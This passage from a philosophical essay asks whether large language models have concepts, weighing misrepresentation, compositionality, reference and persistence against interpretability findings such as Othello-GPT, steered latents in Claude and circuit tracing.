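Most of the research described so far uses "concept" in a minimal sense, and philosophers usually require more. On a demanding view, a system has the concept of a spider only if some internal state carries information about spiders, and the system uses the state because of that information. The state must be able to misrepresent, for example by responding to a ball of fluff as if it were a spider. It must also combine freely with other concepts, support inferences, refer to actual spiders and remain the same concept over time. Philosophers disagree about which of these requirements are essential, but real models provide evidence on each of them.

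### Information that the system uses

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a comparison with climate models to explain why a successful probe isn't enough to show that a language model has a concept. A climate model contains jet streams in the sense that a meteorologist could work out from its numbers where they are. But the program may have no variable that stands for a jet stream, and we wouldn't say it had the concept of one.

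Researchers tested this with Othello-GPT, the small transformer that learned the board game only from lists of moves. They altered its activations so that its record of the board showed one disc in the other colour, and the model then chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The list of moves hadn't changed, so the record must have affected its choices. Normally the record is accurate, which helps explain why the model's moves are legal. The model seems to rely on the record less in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then.

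### Getting something wrong

There has to be a standard of correct use for a state that doesn't come from the state's own behaviour. If a state were about whatever activates it, it could never be wrong. A state that responded to both spiders and balls of fluff would simply represent "spiders or fluff". Beckmann and Queloz describe two candidates for this standard. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge a use correct or incorrect, as they can with a model's answers. Others think the state must have the function of representing something, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Training might give a model's states such functions, because it strengthens the ones that help predict text.

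When researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge. The model misapplied the concept, but the researchers forced it to. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses a mistake that a model made by itself. A transformer nicknamed TaxiGPT learned to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its starting point, destination and earlier turns. Some of its routes implied streets that couldn't exist, and the researchers who trained it concluded that it was far from having learned the street map.

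Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in the model's activations. The problem was the signal that marks the taxi's position on the map. This signal was too weak when the destination was twice as far away as in training, or when the taxi had to make many detours. Noise could then activate the wrong intersection and lead to an illegal turn. If the signal's function is to mark where the taxi is, it was wrong in these cases.

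### Combining concepts and drawing inferences

The philosopher Gareth Evans made the demand that concepts combine freely precise in his *generality constraint*. Under it, someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Tim is tired must also be able to think that Ann is tired and that Tim is tall. A creature that could think of Ann only as tall might have a single response to tall Ann, without separate concepts of Ann and of being tall.

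The experiment in which McCoy and colleagues moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists is one test of this. Models can also apply one procedure to different kinds of things. Asked which month comes eight months after June, Llama 3.1 8B turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. According to Queloz and Beckmann, Feucht and others found in 2026 that the same 28 neurons do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The researchers had expected the model to add months and weekdays using its separate circular representations of them.

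But the combinations aren't entirely free. Beckmann and Queloz describe a circuit that uses an argument's logical form to correctly determine whether it is valid. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can outweigh this circuit. The model is therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about edible fruits. People show a similar bias, so this alone can't be a reason to deny that a model has concepts.

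The constraint also has a stricter version. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) cites the philosopher Patrick Butlin's distinction between combinations that a stimulus can elicit and more substantial abilities to represent things. The experiment with "polite" meets only the weaker version, because the experimenters supplied the new combination.

The best example of inference is a medical one. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. To find out whether it had simply learned that these words often occur together, the researchers traced how much each feature contributed to later ones. The main route ran through features for preeclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that the prompt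 didn't name. Features for a rival diagnosis, disease of the bile system, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

The model had therefore used the illness to get from some symptoms to others. The evidence comes from one prompt about one illness, and the tracing misses anything the researchers' features can't capture. But a simple association between the words of the prompt and the answer wouldn't explain the result.

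### From word forms to meaning

The best-known argument against models having concepts concerns reference. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, even in principle. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A language model's training text contains only the forms of words, as strings of characters.
2. Meaning connects those forms with something else, such as things in the world or what a speaker intends to convey.
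3. The forms alone don't reveal this connection. Learning it requires some contact with the things themselves.
4. A system trained only on text therefore can't learn meaning.

The first premise is no longer true of many models, which also learn from images. But most of the experiments in the previous sections concern text, so it still matters whether the argument works for a model trained only on text.

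One reply is that the second premise is at least partly false. On *inferential role* theories, much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words. Nobody understands "bachelor" without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried", and text is full of evidence about such connections. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model's MLP layers can supply these connections, for example by activating features for "mammal" and "furry" when a feature for "cat" is active.

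But connections between words may not be enough to determine what they refer to. A model can learn from text that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand, and that the heart is slightly to the left. A being that had never encountered a body or a place could learn all of this and still not know which side is left.

The other main reply rejects the third premise. According to *externalism*, what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker. People today can talk about Aristotle without any contact with him, because they use the name as others in their community do. A model might refer to spiders in the same way, by using the word as the people who wrote its training text did.

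Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that deference sometimes settles what a person has said. In their example, Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in a window and repeats this without knowing which kind of bat it is. What she reports depends on what the first speaker meant. But they consider such cases rare. A speaker usually has to intend one meaning or the other, and they argue that models have no intentions.

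Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection depends on intention, so evidence from inside a model is relevant. If the vector at "bat" differs between a cricket report and a book about caves, the model has a state that separates the two meanings and can guide what it writes next. That is part of what an intention does. Whether it is enough depends on what else an intention requires. For instance, they say that a speaker can't intend a meaning that they have no reason to think the audience will recognise.

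Othello-GPT suggests that the third premise is partly right. The model was trained only on the names of moves and still recovered the layout of the board, so text can reveal the structure of what it describes. But the names would be the same if people played the game with coins on a tiled floor, so they can't determine which board the moves are about. On the externalist account, the practice of the people who recorded the moves determines that.

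### Lists, trees and the format of thought

Even if a model's words refer to things, it might process language so differently from people that we shouldn't compare its concepts with ours. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, argues for such a difference from the *format* of a transformer's states. By a format, he means a kind of structure that we can identify by what can be done to it and what stays the same afterwards. A set has no order, a list has one, and a tree has more structure than a list because some of its parts contain others. His argument has five steps:

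1. People need formats with more structure than a list to process language. Klein takes this from cognitive science, including Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s.
2. In a model that reads from left to right, later tokens can't change the vectors at earlier positions.
3. Building a tree means attaching later words to earlier ones. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, but in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun, and only the later words show which.
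4. The model can't go back and revise the vector at "fish", so its states have at most the structure of a list.
5. The model therefore doesn't process language as people do. What it models is the text that people have produced, rather than the human ability that produced it.

The second step is true by design, but the fourth is open to question. Klein himself says the argument isn't conclusive, because a later position could store the whole tree up to that point. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this and thinks it would require too much of each position.

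McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that models do something of the kind, at least for short sentences. In their best description of GPT-OSS, each position recorded all the earlier tokens and their roles. But the roles that fitted best at full stops were places in the sequence, which favours Klein's view, because tokens recorded by their place in a sequence form a list.

Klein's conclusion also concerns the format of representations, not their content. He accepts that language models represent the world, and a list can include an item that represents spiders just as a tree structure can. He also rejects the quick argument that a model can't have some ability because it only does statistics or linear algebra. The same argument could be made about people by saying that they only move chemicals around.

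Klein doesn't see his view as deflationary, given his account of what transformers do instead. An automaton is a machine that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. Suppose one goes to state A whenever it reads a 0 and to state B whenever it reads a 1. It needs a thousand steps to read a thousand symbols, but a device that works in parallel can write down all the states at once by replacing each 0 with A and each 1 with B. Klein suggests that a transformer uses similar shortcuts to work out the states of a far more complicated automaton that could have produced its training text.

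If so little structure in the processing is enough, the text itself must contain much of what is needed to continue it. Klein points out that people also do much of their writing by adapting familiar text, as in a routine office email, often without deep understanding. He compares people and models to hummingbirds and butterflies, which both have long tongues because of the shape of the flowers they feed on. On this view, the success of language models is a discovery about language. Klein archived the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument.

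### Many mechanisms for one concept

Beckmann and Queloz think that models have a form of *conceptual understanding*, which consists of having features that connect different manifestations of one thing. This is the lowest of three levels of understanding. At the second level, a model connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. At the highest level, it replaces memorised cases with a general procedure. For example, a small transformer trained on sums modulo 113 first memorised its examples, then learned to add by rotating angles, which gave the right answers to sums it had never seen.

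The Golden Gate Bridge latent is their main example of a concept, partly because its strongest activations are all for that bridge and because it affects what the model writes. Wu objects that amplifying a latent beyond its normal range doesn't by itself show that the model can recognise the bridge in every case or draw every inference about it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues more generally that even if people can describe a feature in their own terms, researchers still have to show that it works in the model as a concept works in human thought. Showing this for some features wouldn't show it for most.

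These objections count strongly against treating a list of labelled latents as a list of concepts, but less strongly against the claim that models have any concepts. The swap from France to China, for instance, changed several answers together, which is how a concept of a country should work.

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the further difficulty that a model usually has many mechanisms for one task, which run in parallel and vary widely in quality. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but also has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. What researchers call "the" Texas feature is a group of related features. Chen and others searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that was enough for a task, while penalising the reuse of connections, and kept finding sets that had little in common.

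It is hard to judge from a few good answers whether a model understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that we can credit a person with the concept of a haiku after a few questions only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Models may misunderstand them in other ways. In one of the paper's examples, which Queloz and Beckmann discuss, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. The study calls this an illusion of understanding.

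Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model could explain the rule and recognise the mistake, so it had some understanding of rhyme. On their account, an answer shows understanding if the model has a sound mechanism, activates it, applies it correctly and lets it determine the output. A wrong answer could result from a failure at any of these steps. Rai and others studied models that failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

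This reply risks excusing any failure. The bracket case supports it, because researchers found the mechanism and changed its influence. For the rhyme, the only evidence is the model's behaviour, which fits both interpretations.

### Keeping a concept between conversations

A narrower complaint is that models have no lasting concepts that new evidence can be attached to. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026), in *Atomic Units of X*, call a model's concepts "soft atoms" because the model generally rebuilds them in each context. They propose a separate store of persistent concepts, which a language model would search and combine. Their experiments measured how well records and messages from three software projects could be grouped under shared concepts, such as a numbered bug report. These results are little evidence of whether a model's own concepts are stable.

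The complaint combines two questions: whether a model uses the same concept in different conversations, and whether the concept can accumulate evidence. The weights can keep a concept stable across conversations. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a feature appears in activations, but the weights dispose the model to produce it. A model still has its weights when no conversation is in progress, much as a person still has the concept of a spider when not thinking about spiders. The same J-lens vectors for countries also worked in several prompts, so the model wasn't forming a new representation of France each time.

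Wu separates the ability to apply a concept from the abilities to acquire and retain one. Two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes would give identical answers about the map, even if only one could draw a new map from reports about another area. If both could learn the new map, but one erased it when the session ended, no question asked during the session would reveal the difference.

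An ordinary language model keeps what it learned in training, but its weights don't change as people use it. If a user describes a newly discovered spider that eats leaves, the model can reason about it only until the conversation ends. To make the information permanent, developers can train the model further or edit its weights. But facts often depend on many neurons, so there is no single record for spiders that they could update. Wu also cites experiments in which researchers edited a model's definition of a concept and struggled to get the change to carry over to particular instances.

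A program can instead save notes and give them to the model next time. Wu doesn't regard information stored outside a system as less genuinely retained. The model and notes together can therefore accumulate evidence even if the model alone can't.

A model that fails to accumulate evidence may still have the concept. A person with severe amnesia may learn nothing new about spiders and still know what a spider is. Someone could insist that a concept must remain open to revision for as long as its owner has it. By that standard, a model's concepts qualify within a conversation but not across conversations.

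### Having concepts and having separate ones

A concept doesn't have to be discrete to meet the six requirements. Suppose a system has ten thousand units, every one of which helps to represent everything, so that "spider" and "scorpion" are overlapping patterns across all of them. The system recognises spiders in photographs and in French, and if it mistakes a ball of fluff for a spider, it corrects itself on a closer look. It understands a story about a spider who sings opera, works out that the singer needs eight shoes, and remembers the story a year later. It learned the word "spider" from people who use it for spiders. When it sees a harvestman, an eight-legged relative of spiders, its spider pattern becomes moderately active.

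This system meets every requirement but fails all three tests of distinctness. No unit is reserved for spiders, any change to the spider pattern also affects how the system represents scorpions, and the pattern can be active to any degree. Someone who denies that the system has the concept of a spider would need to say what it lacks besides separateness. We don't require separateness in people, since we credit a child with the concept without checking for neurons reserved for spiders. Requiring separate states would also rule out tacit knowledge.

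The opposite case exists in every language model. The token "bat" passes all three tests, but on its own it doesn't distinguish the animal from the club.

The generality constraint gives the strongest reason to connect the two questions. If the thoughts that Ann is tall and that Ann is tired share a concept of Ann, the same part should occur in both, as the word "Ann" occurs in both sentences. The formula that McCoy and colleagues fitted to models' vectors shows that a system can reuse a part without keeping it in a separate place, so the shared part need not be a separate symbol, even though the constraint seems to call for one.

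The imagined system could combine its concepts freely only up to a limit, though, because interference would make it start to confuse spiders with scorpions if it had to represent too many things at once.
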